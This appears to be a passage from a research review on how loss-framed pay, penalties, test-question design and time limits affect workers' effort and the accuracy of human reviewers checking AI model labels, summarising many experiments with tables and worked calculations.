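A much stronger version of loss framing gives people the money in advance. *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing* (Fryer, Levitt and colleagues, 2022) tested this in an experiment. Some teachers received a bonus up front and had to return it if their students did not improve enough, while others could earn a bonus at the end of the year.

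An earlier version of the study, *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Loss Aversion*, reported that the loss frame raised mathematics scores by 0.20 to 0.40 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary between students. An increase of 0.20 would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and an increase of 0.40 to about the 66th.

The researchers then ran a second wave, in which the loss frame had no effect. Over both waves together, the estimated improvement was 0.124 standard deviations for the loss frame and 0.051 for the gain frame. Only the loss frame's improvement was statistically significant, but that does not establish that the loss frame was better, because the 0.073 difference between the two estimates could have arisen by chance. The difference between the two waves is more striking, and suggests that the large first result was partly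 luck or depended on conditions that did not recur.

### Online workers paid for accuracy

De Quidt's 2014 experiment resembles label review more closely, because online workers did a tedious task and their pay depended on accuracy. He recruited about 1,450 people on Mechanical Turk to type out 50 distorted strings of letters, numbers and punctuation for a flat $3. Six days later he invited them to do a similar task under a new contract. He would pay them a fixed 50 cents or $2, plus $1.50 or $3 if one of the 50 strings, checked at random, was right. Half the invitations described the accuracy payment as an addition to low basic pay, and half described it as a deduction from high basic pay if the string was wrong.

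Workers with the penalty wording typed about 3.6 percentage points more of the strings correctly (0.18 standard deviations), or just under two more strings in 50. Workers who accepted the penalty contract had been no more accurate in the first task than those who accepted the bonus contract, and controlling for their earlier performance did not change the result.

Loss aversion is a doubtful explanation for this improvement. If a loss frame works by making the same money feel like more, doubling the money should help at least as much. In de Quidt's model, a λ of 2 makes a loss frame equivalent to a 50% larger bonus. Yet raising the amount at stake from $1.50 to $3 had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on accuracy. People may have inferred from the penalty wording that the employer expected correct answers, or the true framing effect may be smaller than the estimate.

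In DellaVigna and Pope's large experiment, also on Mechanical Turk, people had ten minutes to press two keys alternately as many times as they could. The loss frame produced only slightly more key presses than an equal bonus, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. Fast typing requires effort but little judgement, so if framing increased raw effort by much, this task should have shown it.

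### Large effects in the laboratory and small ones at work

Ferraro and Tracy's 2022 meta-analysis, which Pierce and colleagues discuss, covers 26 experiments that randomly assigned people to equivalent gain or loss contracts, drawn from 20 publications. It includes the studies of the factory workers and teachers, DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, and an earlier version of Pierce and colleagues' work with car dealers. It excludes De Quidt's recruitment experiment because workers could turn the offer down.

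| Experiments | Average advantage of the loss frame, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| Laboratory | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.56 |
| Laboratory-style tasks outside the laboratory | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.43 |
| Field | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 |

The effect was similar whether the contract set a single target or took away money for each unit of missing output. It was larger when workers received the money in advance (0.24) than when they only read about it (0.08), but the difference was not statistically significant.

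The laboratory figure is probably too high. Half the laboratory experiments had 114 participants or fewer, and the results of small experiments vary a lot by chance. If researchers mostly publish the ones that show a clear effect, the published average will be higher than the true effect. Ferraro and Tracy found larger effects in less precise studies, which is the pattern this would produce. They corrected for it with trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the results are symmetrical around the average. The average fell to 0.02 for the laboratory experiments and to zero for all the experiments together.

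This adjustment is rough because the small studies were mostly done in laboratories, where framing might actually work better, perhaps because the tasks are simpler. The adjusted laboratory figure could be anywhere from −0.19 to 0.23, so a useful effect is still possible. The field estimate is more precise and makes a large average benefit in ordinary work unlikely.

Ferraro and Tracy also ran a larger laboratory experiment with 268 students at Georgia State University. In four-minute rounds, the students counted the ones in grids of 25 zeros and ones. To make effort a real choice, the researchers let them take 20-second breaks that paid 30 cents each. In one round, students earned 25 cents for each correct grid, up to 100 grids. In another, they received $25 in cash at the start and gave back 25 cents for each correct grid short of 100. Every student worked under both contracts, in an order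 that varied between sessions.

Participants completed an average of 30.2 grids under the loss frame and 29.3 under the gain frame. The difference of 0.9 grids, or 0.12 standard deviations, was statistically significant but about a third of the average effect in earlier laboratory experiments.

The design may have weakened the loss frame, because it is hard to think of money as your own when you are certain to lose most of it. No student completed more than 50 grids, so everyone lost at least half of the $25, and a typical student handed back about $17.50. De Quidt cites an experiment by Brooks and colleagues in which a very high target led fewer people to accept a penalty contract and lowered the performance of those who did. A reviewer who expects to keep most of the advance might respond more strongly to the loss frame.

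Other results are more favourable to loss frames. In a study of about 1,000 workers on the outskirts of Ugandan towns, Bulte, List and Van Soest (2019) found higher output under loss contracts than under equivalent gain contracts. In the experiments in *Do People Anticipate Loss Aversion?*, people also worked harder to keep money than to earn it. Framing can therefore affect effort outside a student laboratory, and its effect may differ between jobs even though the field average is near zero.

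The most recent experiment suggests that the effect of loss framing may also depend on workers' gender and on whether they are competing. Ludwig, Santos-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Competition and Loss Framing in a Real-Effort Task*, studied 217 people. Women performed worse under a loss frame alone and under competition alone, but with both together they performed much better than those separate results would predict. The sample is small for comparing men and women under several arrangements, so the pattern needs replication before an employer acts on it.

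### How people avoid losses without working better

The experiment with car dealers shows how a loss frame can backfire. A manufacturer paid its dealers large monthly bonuses for reaching 110% of a sales target, with separate targets for two groups of models. Selling the car that reached the threshold earned an average dealer $22,300 in one group and $12,000 in the other. The manufacturer had read about loss aversion and wanted to pay the bonuses in advance, then take back whatever dealers failed to earn.

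Pierce and colleagues persuaded the car manufacturer to run a trial first. Of 1,227 dealers in the programme, 294 agreed to take part, and the researchers randomly assigned local markets to have bonuses paid in advance or, as usual, afterwards. They compared sales over the first four months.

Dealers with prepaid bonuses sold an average of 2.31 fewer cars a month than they otherwise would have, a fall of almost 4%. This result was only marginally significant (p = 0.086), so it is weak evidence of harm, though the 95% confidence interval, from about 4.9 fewer cars to 0.3 more, is stronger evidence against a large benefit. If the estimate is right, the affected dealers lost $45 million in revenue over the four months. Unlike a change of wording, prepayment also costs the payer money, because it amounts to an interest-free loan.

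Sales fell for the models with the smaller bonus. For those with the larger bonus, average sales hardly changed, but fewer dealers finished the month just short of the target. Some had pushed their sales over it, while others had sold less, and there are signs that they turned to the models with the smaller bonus instead. Dealers can also bring a sale forward or delay it until the next month, which affects their bonus without adding a sale.

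Pierce and colleagues conclude that a loss frame motivates people to avoid losses, which does not always mean working harder. Suppose a worker must produce at least 80 units to end up with a £2 bonus. A safe method always produces 80. A more ambitious method produces 120 units 70% of the time and 60 units otherwise, for an average of 102. Its 30% chance of forfeiting the bonus costs the worker 60 pence on average, which feels like 60 pence under a gain frame but £1.20 under a loss frame with a λ of 2. If the worker would otherwise value the ambitious method £1 more, perhaps because it is more interesting, they will choose it under the gain frame but choose the safe method under the loss frame, lowering average output by 22 units.

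When workers can avoid a loss only by doing better work, this problem disappears, and theory predicts that a loss frame will never reduce output. Many laboratory tasks are like that, which may be another reason why loss frames do well there. Someone who has to count grids for four minutes can do little except count faster, while most jobs offer more ways to get around a target.

One of those ways is to neglect whatever the employer does not measure. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, introduced pay for quantity in Chinese factories and hired inspectors to check quality in secret. Workers produced more, but quality fell. Quality held up at the Nanjing factory, perhaps because the workers there knew about the checks. Paying for quantity creates this risk under either frame, and a loss frame that strengthens the incentive should make it worse.

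Loss aversion can also favour quality when people stand to lose money for poor work. Rubin, Samek and Sheremeta paid people for the quantity and quality of their work. When the reward for quality was weak, loss-averse participants shifted their attention from quantity to quality more than others did. An employer who wants careful work should therefore tie the possible loss to errors rather than to slow output.

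Loss framing may also encourage cheating. In a laboratory experiment by Grolleau, Kocher and Sutan, people searched for pairs of numbers that added up to ten. They cheated more under the loss frame, and its estimated effect on their real output was, if anything, negative.

### Who accepts a penalty contract

In de Quidt's 2014 experiment, 42% of workers accepted the offer with the bonus wording, and the penalty wording raised acceptance by about ten percentage points. Loss aversion predicts the opposite, that people will avoid penalty contracts. The published version, de Quidt (2018), reports six recruitment experiments. The penalty wording increased acceptance in four of them, and none showed that workers disliked penalty contracts.

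A likely reason is that the penalty offer states a higher basic pay. A job that pays 50 cents plus a possible $3 is instead described as having basic pay of $3.50, and workers in a follow-up survey saw the penalty contracts as more generous. The penalty offer's advantage disappeared in two experiments that changed which parts of the offer stood out. Workers attracted by the higher figure may be disappointed when money is deducted, and an experiment with a single short task cannot show how many would leave.

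Most people who have tried both contracts prefer the gain frame. After working a round under each, 66% of Ferraro and Tracy's students chose the gain frame for another round, 22% chose the loss frame, and the rest had no preference. The students had just handed back most of an advance, which may have put them off the loss frame. Still, people's choices after trying both contracts probably predict who would stay in a job better than their responses to one unfamiliar offer.

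The students who chose the loss frame had completed about 3.5 more grids under it than under the gain frame, while it had almost no effect on the others. But under the gain frame they had completed 2.6 fewer grids than the others, so the loss frame only brought them up to about the same level. An employer who offered only penalty contracts would therefore not attract better workers, and might lose the larger group who dislike such contracts. Letting each worker choose would avoid that, but the employer would have to run two pay schemes.

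Some people may choose a loss frame to make themselves work harder. Bulte and colleagues suggest this may be why loss contracts did little harm to their Ugandan workers' well-being. De Quidt tested the idea in his recruitment experiments, and it did not seem to explain why people accepted penalty contracts.

Of the car dealers, 336 declined to join the trial and another 597 never replied. Many of those who stayed out did not want the accounting work of prepayment. Every participating dealer who owed unearned money repaid it, although the average monthly repayment, when one was due, was more than $28,000. Crowd workers with little savings might find it much harder to return money they had already spent. Many countries also restrict deductions from wages, so an employer should check the local rules before taking money back from staff. Wording like that in the Nanjing letters avoids repayment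 because the employer keeps the money until the result is known.

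## Penalties and loss-framed pay for reviewers who see the model's label

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether reviewers of model labels behave differently when the same pay is described as a bonus or as a deduction. Some experiments have charged people for mistakes while showing them AI advice. But adding a penalty also raises the amount at stake, so any change in behavior could come from the wording or the money.

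### Fake hotel reviews

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked crowd workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Workers answered, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI was wrong on half the reviews.

The first version of the paper, from October 2024, described two experiments, with 85 and 76 people after exclusions. Some workers earned fixed pay, while others started with a bonus of $2 and lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, or started with $1 and lost 10 cents. Haduong and Smith concluded that people used the AI's advice more appropriately when they had more at stake.

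The evidence for this was weak. The effects were very small, and final accuracy was 48% or 49% in every group, no better than guessing. A worker's third mistake used up the whole $2 bonus, so later mistakes carried no penalty. The researchers also rejected about 75% of submissions, so the remaining workers may have been unusually careful whatever their pay. No group was offered an equal bonus described as a gain, so any effect could have come from the money alone rather than the loss framing.

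A later version of the paper reports a larger experiment on Prolific, with 302 people, and no longer supports the original conclusion. Each person judged 24 reviews, eight under each of three pay rules. One rule paid 50 cents for a right answer, another also deducted 80 cents for a wrong one, and the last set a time limit. A third of the participants saw only the AI's verdict, a third also saw highlighted words that had influenced it, and the rest saw a short explanation by ChatGPT.

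To measure reliance, Haduong and Smith tracked how often people who started with a wrong answer switched when the AI was right, and how often people who started with a right answer kept it when the AI was wrong. The table shows how the penalty changed each measure, compared with the bonus alone.

| What people saw with the verdict | Switched to right advice | Kept their own right answer |
|---|---|---|
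| Nothing | Little change | Fell by 6% |
| Highlighted words | Rose | No change |
| ChatGPT's explanation | Fell by 5% | Fell by 8% |

Only the 8% fall was statistically significant (p = 0.016 after correction for multiple comparisons). The measures are also very noisy. Each person saw four wrong verdicts under each pay rule and had answered correctly beforehand about half the time, so the second measure depends on about two answers per person.

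The penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study responded to a bonus in much the same way.

People had little chance to benefit from the extra time, since unaided people can spot these fake reviews only about 55% of the time. At that accuracy, someone would earn an average of 27.5 cents a review under the bonus rule and lose 8.5 cents under the penalty rule, where breaking even takes 61.5% accuracy. Haduong and Smith also topped up the pay of anyone who earned less than $20 an hour, so the penalties may not have reduced the weakest performers' final pay.

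Explanations may have mattered more than the penalty. People who saw ChatGPT's explanations were significantly more accurate than the other two groups. This is surprising, because the researchers had simply asked ChatGPT to justify whichever verdict the AI had given. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper's accuracy table gives identical numbers for all three groups, apparently by mistake. Under the bonus rule, the explanations also improved both measures of reliance, but the penalty cancelled this benefit.

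### Penalties when the advice is nearly always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report a more encouraging result in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose an AI model that got almost all of them wrong. In three experiments of 812 to 853 people each, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. For the others, answers had no effect on pay. Half the participants could see AI advice, which they had to ask for in the first two experiments. In the third, it appeared automatically, much as a model label does.

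The table shows the results for people with access to the advice.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Times they asked for advice, of 6 | Right answers | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | No | 5.44 | 10% | 1% |
| Advice on request | Yes | 4.93 | 17% | 2% |
| Advice on request, with reminders of the stakes | No | 5.27 | 11% | 2% |
| Advice on request, with reminders of the stakes | Yes | 4.53 | 16% | 8% |
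| Advice shown automatically | No | – | 7% | 1% |
| Advice shown automatically | Yes | – | 14% | 7% |

The gain in right answers appeared in all three experiments and is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the last two, the stakes didn't improve accuracy among people without AI advice, who got about 27% right with or without them. This suggests that people with advice improved because they ignored more of it. If they had mainly been looking up answers elsewhere, the people without advice should have improved too.

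Even so, the stakes reduced over-reliance only slightly. When advice appeared automatically and money was at stake, people still answered about 79% of the questions wrongly, losing an average of 6.5 cents a question when declining would have cost nothing. The experiments also do not show what happens with a good model. If most of the advice had been right, people who trusted it less would probably have done worse.

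Loss aversion might have made people more willing to decline. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong answer loses, answering raises expected pay if a person is more than 50% sure. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) should answer only if more than 67% sure. But the comparison group had nothing at stake, so the experiments cannot separate loss aversion from the ordinary effect of money. A direct test would keep the payments the same and change only the wording. For example, participants could start with 60 cents and lose 10 cents for each question they declined and 20 cents for each wrong answer. Their final pay would be the same as under the original rule.

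### Loss frames and trust in an algorithm

*Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (Bizer, Filiz and colleagues, 2024) came closest to isolating the effect of loss framing. After a tedious coding task, 100 students received €5 in cash and could then lose €3 of it on an investment decision. Another 100 earned €2 and could gain €3. Everyone chose either an algorithm or a human expert to make the decision. In both groups, the algorithm gave a 70% chance of ending up with €5 and the expert a 60% chance.

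The expert was the worse choice, but 23% of the students in the loss frame chose the expert, compared with 9% in the gain frame (p = 0.007). Loss aversion alone cannot explain this, because someone who especially dislikes losing €3 has more reason to avoid the expert. Bizer and colleagues suggest that people trust algorithms less when the consequences feel more serious. But they also cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2023) in which trust in computer advice did not depend on whether people faced gains or losses.

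The students handed over a single decision and never judged a case themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how carefully people would check labels. If it does apply to checking labels, a loss frame could make reviewers distrust even a good model. Haduong and Smith also cite *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) as a successful use of loss-framed pay, but that paper studied how people respond to machines that make human-like mistakes, not the wording of pay.

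### How a penalty changes the bar for objecting

A penalty can affect both how well reviewers can spot errors and how much evidence they need before they object to a label. *Signal detection theory*, a framework for studying decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates these two effects.

Suppose something about a label makes a reviewer suspicious. The *evidence ratio* is how likely that suspicion is if the label is wrong, divided by how likely it is if the label is right. If 60% of wrong labels and 6% of right ones raise the same suspicion, the ratio is 10. Even with a ratio this high, a reviewer who objected each time would usually be mistaken if the error rate (*p*) were 5%, because in 1,000 labels the suspicion would arise for 30 wrong ones and 57 right ones.

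The reviewer also has to consider what each mistake costs. The stakes on wrong labels are the difference in pay between catching an error and missing it. The stakes on right labels are the difference between leaving a right label alone and changing it. Objecting pays on average when

*p* × (chance of this evidence if the label is wrong) × (stakes on wrong labels)

is greater than

(1 − *p*) × (chance of this evidence if the label is right) × (stakes on right labels)

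Rearranging this gives the bar for objecting:

evidence ratio > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (stakes on right labels)/(stakes on wrong labels)

With an error rate of 5% and equal stakes, the bar for objecting is 0.95/0.05, or 19. If the stakes are 19 times as high on wrong labels as on correct ones, the bar falls to 1, and the reviewer should object whenever the evidence points even slightly towards an error.

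A fine for every wrong final label doesn't change how much evidence reviewers need before they object to the model's label. If a right final label earns *R* and a wrong one costs *L*, a missed error and a needless correction each leave the reviewer *R* + *L* worse off than a right label would, however large the fine is. Framing the pay as a loss doesn't change the evidence needed either, if people weigh both losses equally, because the difference becomes *R* + λ*L* for both mistakes, where λ is the weight people give losses relative to gains. Fines and loss frames can still give reviewers a reason to check more carefully. To make them object on weaker evidence, the employer has to fine missed errors more than needless corrections, or pay more for caught errors.

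The next table shows the effect of unequal stakes on 1,000 labels, 5% of which are wrong. *Discernment* (d′) is how well a reviewer can tell right labels from wrong ones. It is the gap, in standard deviations, between the average strength of the evidence of error for wrong labels and for right ones. The table assumes that this evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of label, and that a reviewer who catches an error also supplies the right label.

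| Stakes on wrong labels, compared with right ones | d′ | Bar | Errors caught, of 50 | Right labels changed, of 950 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 19 | 16 | 6 | 96.0% |
| 5 times as high | 2 | 3.8 | 32 | 45 | 93.6% |
| 19 times as high | 2 | 1 | 42 | 151 | 84.1% |
| Equal | 3 | 19 | 35 | 6 | 97.9% |

In the first three rows, the reviewer is equally good at telling correct labels from wrong ones. Raising the stakes on wrong labels reduces missed errors only by adding needless corrections, and accuracy falls well below the 95% that the employer would get by accepting every label. In the last row, the reviewer is better at telling them apart, perhaps because of clearer rules or more careful reading, and catches more than twice as many errors without spoiling more correct labels.

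Unequal stakes can still be right for some work. If missing a tumour does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm falls by more than half from the first row to the third. The employer should then set the stakes in proportion to the harm. The same penalties would badly damage a dataset where both mistakes matter equally.

The formula also shows why reviewers may miss more errors as a model improves, even if they check every label. At an error rate of 1%, the bar with equal stakes is 99. Under a rule that rewards overall accuracy, the reviewer with a d′ of 2 would earn the most by using that bar, and would be expected to miss 90% of the errors.

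### Unequal penalties in an experiment

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, tested unequal penalties. Participants read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. They then saw the prediction of a computer program that was right 68% of the time, and could change their answer.

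Each group with penalties had 20 people, who earned 20 pence for every right prediction. One group lost 20 pence for either mistake. Another lost 50 pence for wrongly predicting a new crime but only 10 pence for failing to predict one, and a further group had these penalties reversed. The researchers compared them with people from an earlier study who had no money at stake. These are the results after people had seen the program's advice:

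| Penalties | New crime wrongly predicted | New crime not predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 42.3% | 61.6% |
| Equal | 40.3% | 40.4% | 59.6% |
| Higher for wrongly predicting a crime | 30.2% | 48.3% | 61.1% |
| Higher for failing to predict a crime | 49.0% | 33.5% | 58.4% |

The first two columns of results show that people made fewer of the mistakes that cost 50 pence and more of those that cost 10 pence, as the theory predicts. No kind of penalty raised accuracy, and the groups are too small to show that the penalties lowered it. The evidence that people's predictions changed is stronger, since the change was already statistically significant before they saw the advice.

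People also adjusted their predictions in the right direction, but by less than the financial incentives justified. When the higher penalty was for wrongly predicting a new crime, predicting one made financial sense only if its probability was above 70%. With the penalties reversed, the cut-off was 30%. People predicted a new crime only 6.8 percentage points less often in the first case and 10.9 points more often in the second.

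None of these penalties made people more or less likely to change their answer after seeing the program's advice. But the penalties were for mistakes about defendants, and participants had no reason to think the program's errors were mostly of one kind. A reviewer who is penalized more for missing a wrong model label would have a more direct reason to question the model.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also paid two groups 10 pence whenever they agreed with the program, right or wrong. In one group, people who disagreed gained 50 pence if they were right and lost 20 pence if they were wrong, so it paid to disagree when they were at least 43% sure of their own answer. In the other group, they gained 20 pence or lost 50, so they had to be at least 86% sure for disagreeing to pay. After seeing the program's advice, both groups changed their answers more often than people with no money at stake,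 and the difference between the two groups was not significant. They seem to have responded more to the idea of being paid to agree than to the amounts they could gain or lose by disagreeing.

The group with the harsher rule had the highest accuracy in the experiment, 64.5%, which is plausible because the program was more accurate than the participants. But such a rule makes little sense for label review, because an employer who wants agreement with the model can use its labels directly.

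### Why people miss rare cases

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets, such as weapons in airport X-rays, the *prevalence effect*. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using images of white blood cells, some of which were cancerous. The study had no model labels, but looking for rare cancerous cells poses the same problem as looking for rare wrong labels.

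They first reanalysed experiments with students who did the task for course credit. Students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when these made up 10% of all cells. Taking a majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate, because voting amplifies a mistake that most people make. For example, if each of three people independently misses an error 60% of the time, the majority will miss it 65% of the time. An employer therefore cannot count on extra reviewers to catch rare errors.

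Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. In each contest, the top 12 won between $1 and $30. A third of the images were test questions. People learned the right answers to these straight away, and only these counted towards the prizes. In every group, 20% of the other images were cancerous.

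The researchers varied the share of cancerous cells among the test questions (20% or 50%) and how people answered (yes or no, or a slider for the probability that a cell was cancerous), which gave four groups.

When 20% of the test questions showed cancerous cells, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the other images and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When the test questions were balanced, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms, as they would if they needed less evidence to call a cell cancerous. The two error rates were therefore much closer together.

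Epping and colleagues treat the balanced questions as a way to correct a bias, but the prizes may also have led people to lower their bar. Since only the test questions counted toward prizes, the best bar for someone answering yes or no was 4 when 20% of those questions were cancerous, and 1 when half were. People could have lowered their bar because they thought cancerous cells were more common, or because doing so improved their chances of a prize. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Either way, changing the mix of test questions works much like penalizing one kind of error more than the other.

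Using the slider answers also reduced misses. When 20% of the test questions showed cancerous cells, combining nine yes/no answers per image still missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Averaging nine probabilities missed far fewer, because people who would otherwise have answered "no" could express their doubt by answering "40% likely".

The researchers then corrected the probabilities using the test questions, where they knew the truth. They fitted this formula:

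ln[f/(1 − f)] = α × ln[s/(1 − s)] + β

Here *s* is the stated probability, *f* is the corrected probability, and ln is the natural logarithm. The number α stretches or shrinks the answers, and β moves them all up or down. Correcting each person's answers separately did not help, and individuals' misses rose to 58%. Averaging these answers still left the probabilities too low. About three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous.

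Applying the formula again to the averages fixed most of this. Misses fell to about 9%, and false alarms occurred on about 3% of healthy cells. Neural networks trained on these labels also missed fewer cancerous cells than networks trained on the other labels from the groups where 20% of test questions showed cancerous cells.

The equivalent in label review would be to ask several reviewers how likely each model label is to be wrong, then adjust their average answers using test questions. The employer could choose the threshold afterwards, without finding a penalty that leads every reviewer to the right one. But this would require several judgements per label, and if reviewers all lean towards the same model label, their averages might be much harder to correct.

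## Time limits and pacing

Bonuses, penalties and test questions give reviewers a reason to look harder, and looking harder takes time. Employers also control that time directly.

In the earlier piece-rate example, at 10 pence an item, a 48-second check costs the reviewer 22 pence more in lost earnings than a 15-second glance. Each of these rules changes what a second of checking costs or achieves:

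- A *limit per item* closes the item, or stops the pay, after a set time. Seconds beyond the limit earn the reviewer nothing, and time saved on an easy item can't go to a hard one. A hard limit of 30 seconds makes the 48-second check impossible.
- A *limit for a whole batch*, like the five minutes in the distorted-photograph experiment, lets the reviewer divide the time. A second spent on one label comes out of another, so it is worth spending wherever it does the most good.
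- A *minimum viewing time* keeps the "accept" button locked. With a 30-second minimum, glancing saves only 18 seconds, and a careful check costs 6 pence in lost earnings instead of 22. The lock can't make anyone read, though.
- A *delay* shows the item first and the model's label some seconds later. Reading during the delay costs no earnings, because there is nothing to accept yet, and the label can't influence what the reviewer notices.

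### What another second buys

People tend to catch more errors when they take longer, but each extra second helps less than the one before. A simple curve for this speed–accuracy trade-off is

q(t) = 0.715 × (1 − e^(−t/9))

Here *t* is the number of seconds spent on a label, q(t) is the chance of noticing that a wrong label is wrong, and e is about 2.718. The curve passes through two results from an experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). People rejected 48% of deliberately wrong AI predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The curve levels off at 71.5% because this reviewer misses some errors however long they take. An eleventh second raises the chance of catching an error by about 2.5 percentage points, and a twenty-sixth by about half a point.

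Suppose a reviewer has 300 seconds to check 30 labels, four of which are wrong. On average, three of the errors are among the ten labels with the lowest model confidence, and one is among the other 20. The last column gives the results if the errors are equally likely to be in any of the labels, regardless of the model's confidence.

| Seconds on each of the ten doubtful labels | Seconds on each of the other 20 | Errors caught, of 4 | Errors caught if confidence is meaningless |
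|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Spending all the time on the ten doubtful labels gains little, because the last few seconds on each catch almost no more errors. It beats an even split only if those ten labels contain at least 70% of the errors. Spending 20 seconds on each doubtful label and 5 on each confident one is close to the best possible split for this curve. But if reading an item takes five seconds, a five-second check catches nothing, and the reviewer should give the confident labels either more time or none. A limit of 10 seconds per item would rule out both uneven splits, while a limit of 300 seconds for the batch would allow all three.

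Rastogi and colleagues prove that the best plan is to spend the minimum time on labels the model is confident about and all the remaining time on doubtful ones. Their proof assumes that extra time on a confident label never improves the result, since the model is usually right about those labels. In the example, extra time always helps a little, so the reviewer should leave the doubtful labels before time runs out and spend what remains on the confident ones.

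### Giving people more time where the model is unsure

The two points on the curve come from 47 people on Mechanical Turk, who predicted whether students would pass a course. They saw facts about each student, such as past failures and hours of study, along with an AI's prediction, which came from a simple statistical model. They practised on 15 students and were told that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. Nobody could move on before the time ran out. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions to see whether people would notice.

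The rise from 48% to 67% was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. Rastogi and colleagues estimate a gain of one percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. For the other 28 students, people disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time however long they had, although the reported accuracy implies that the AI was wrong about seven of them. More time seems to have helped people catch errors they knew enough to spot, but not harder ones.

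In a second experiment, 479 people judged 40 students each. They had three useful facts that the AI lacked, so they could in principle correct it. The researchers varied how they divided the time:

| Group | Seconds where the AI was unsure | Seconds where it was confident | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 25 | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
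| Equal time | 18 | 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| More time where the AI was unsure | 25 | 10 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 | 10 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Moving time to the cases where the AI was unsure had almost no effect by itself. It helped only when people could also see the AI's confidence, and it is unclear whether the extra time contributed, because no group saw the AI's confidence without it. People who got more time without an explanation also followed the AI less often when it was confident, perhaps because the longer time limits drew attention to its weakest predictions.

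Seeing a wrong AI prediction reduced accuracy far more than having too little time did. With 25 seconds per case, people got 61.8% of the doubtful cases right when they didn't see the AI's wrong answer and 37.5% when they did. An employer might therefore improve accuracy more by delaying the AI's label than by extending the time limit.

### Time pressure and when the advice appears

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, compared showing people AI advice immediately with asking them to answer first. For 20 minutes, 316 Prolific workers used written rules to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one the remaining 20%. Workers scored half a point for a second-best answer. Half the workers saw a clock for the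 whole session and a 60-second timer for each puzzle. The timer turned red at zero, but workers could continue.

| AI advice | Timer | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Shown with the puzzle | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
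| Shown after a first answer | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

When people saw the advice from the start, the timer almost doubled their speed and lowered accuracy by only three points, but over-reliance rose from 41% to 59%, a statistically significant increase. Overall accuracy hid much of this harm, as it does in label review. Asking for an answer before showing the advice kept over-reliance under the timer to 44%, but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle.

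In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues found that answering before seeing the advice improved accuracy only for people who over-relied on it, meaning the half who followed bad advice more often. Under the timer, this half scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The other half were about as accurate either way, and faster when they saw the advice first. People who over-relied in the first ten minutes also tended to do so in the last ten, so an employer could plant errors early on to decide which reviewers should answer before seeing the label.

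In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the same researchers switched the timer on and off between five-minute blocks. Once people had worked under the timer, they kept up a similar pace without it. If an employer tries out a tight deadline, workers may keep rushing after it is lifted.

The effect of a time limit also depends on which part of the decision it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered, saw AI advice and could then revise their answer. Less time for the first answer didn't consistently increase reliance on the AI, and less time for revising usually reduced it. People under time pressure may choose whichever answer takes the least work, which is the model's label in ordinary label review but their own answer once they have given one.

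### Pathologists with ten seconds

In the most relevant recent experiment, reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They first worked without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a 10-second countdown.

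Without AI, the countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI, the error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, a difference that chance could explain. Good AI advice may therefore offset some of the harm of a short time limit.

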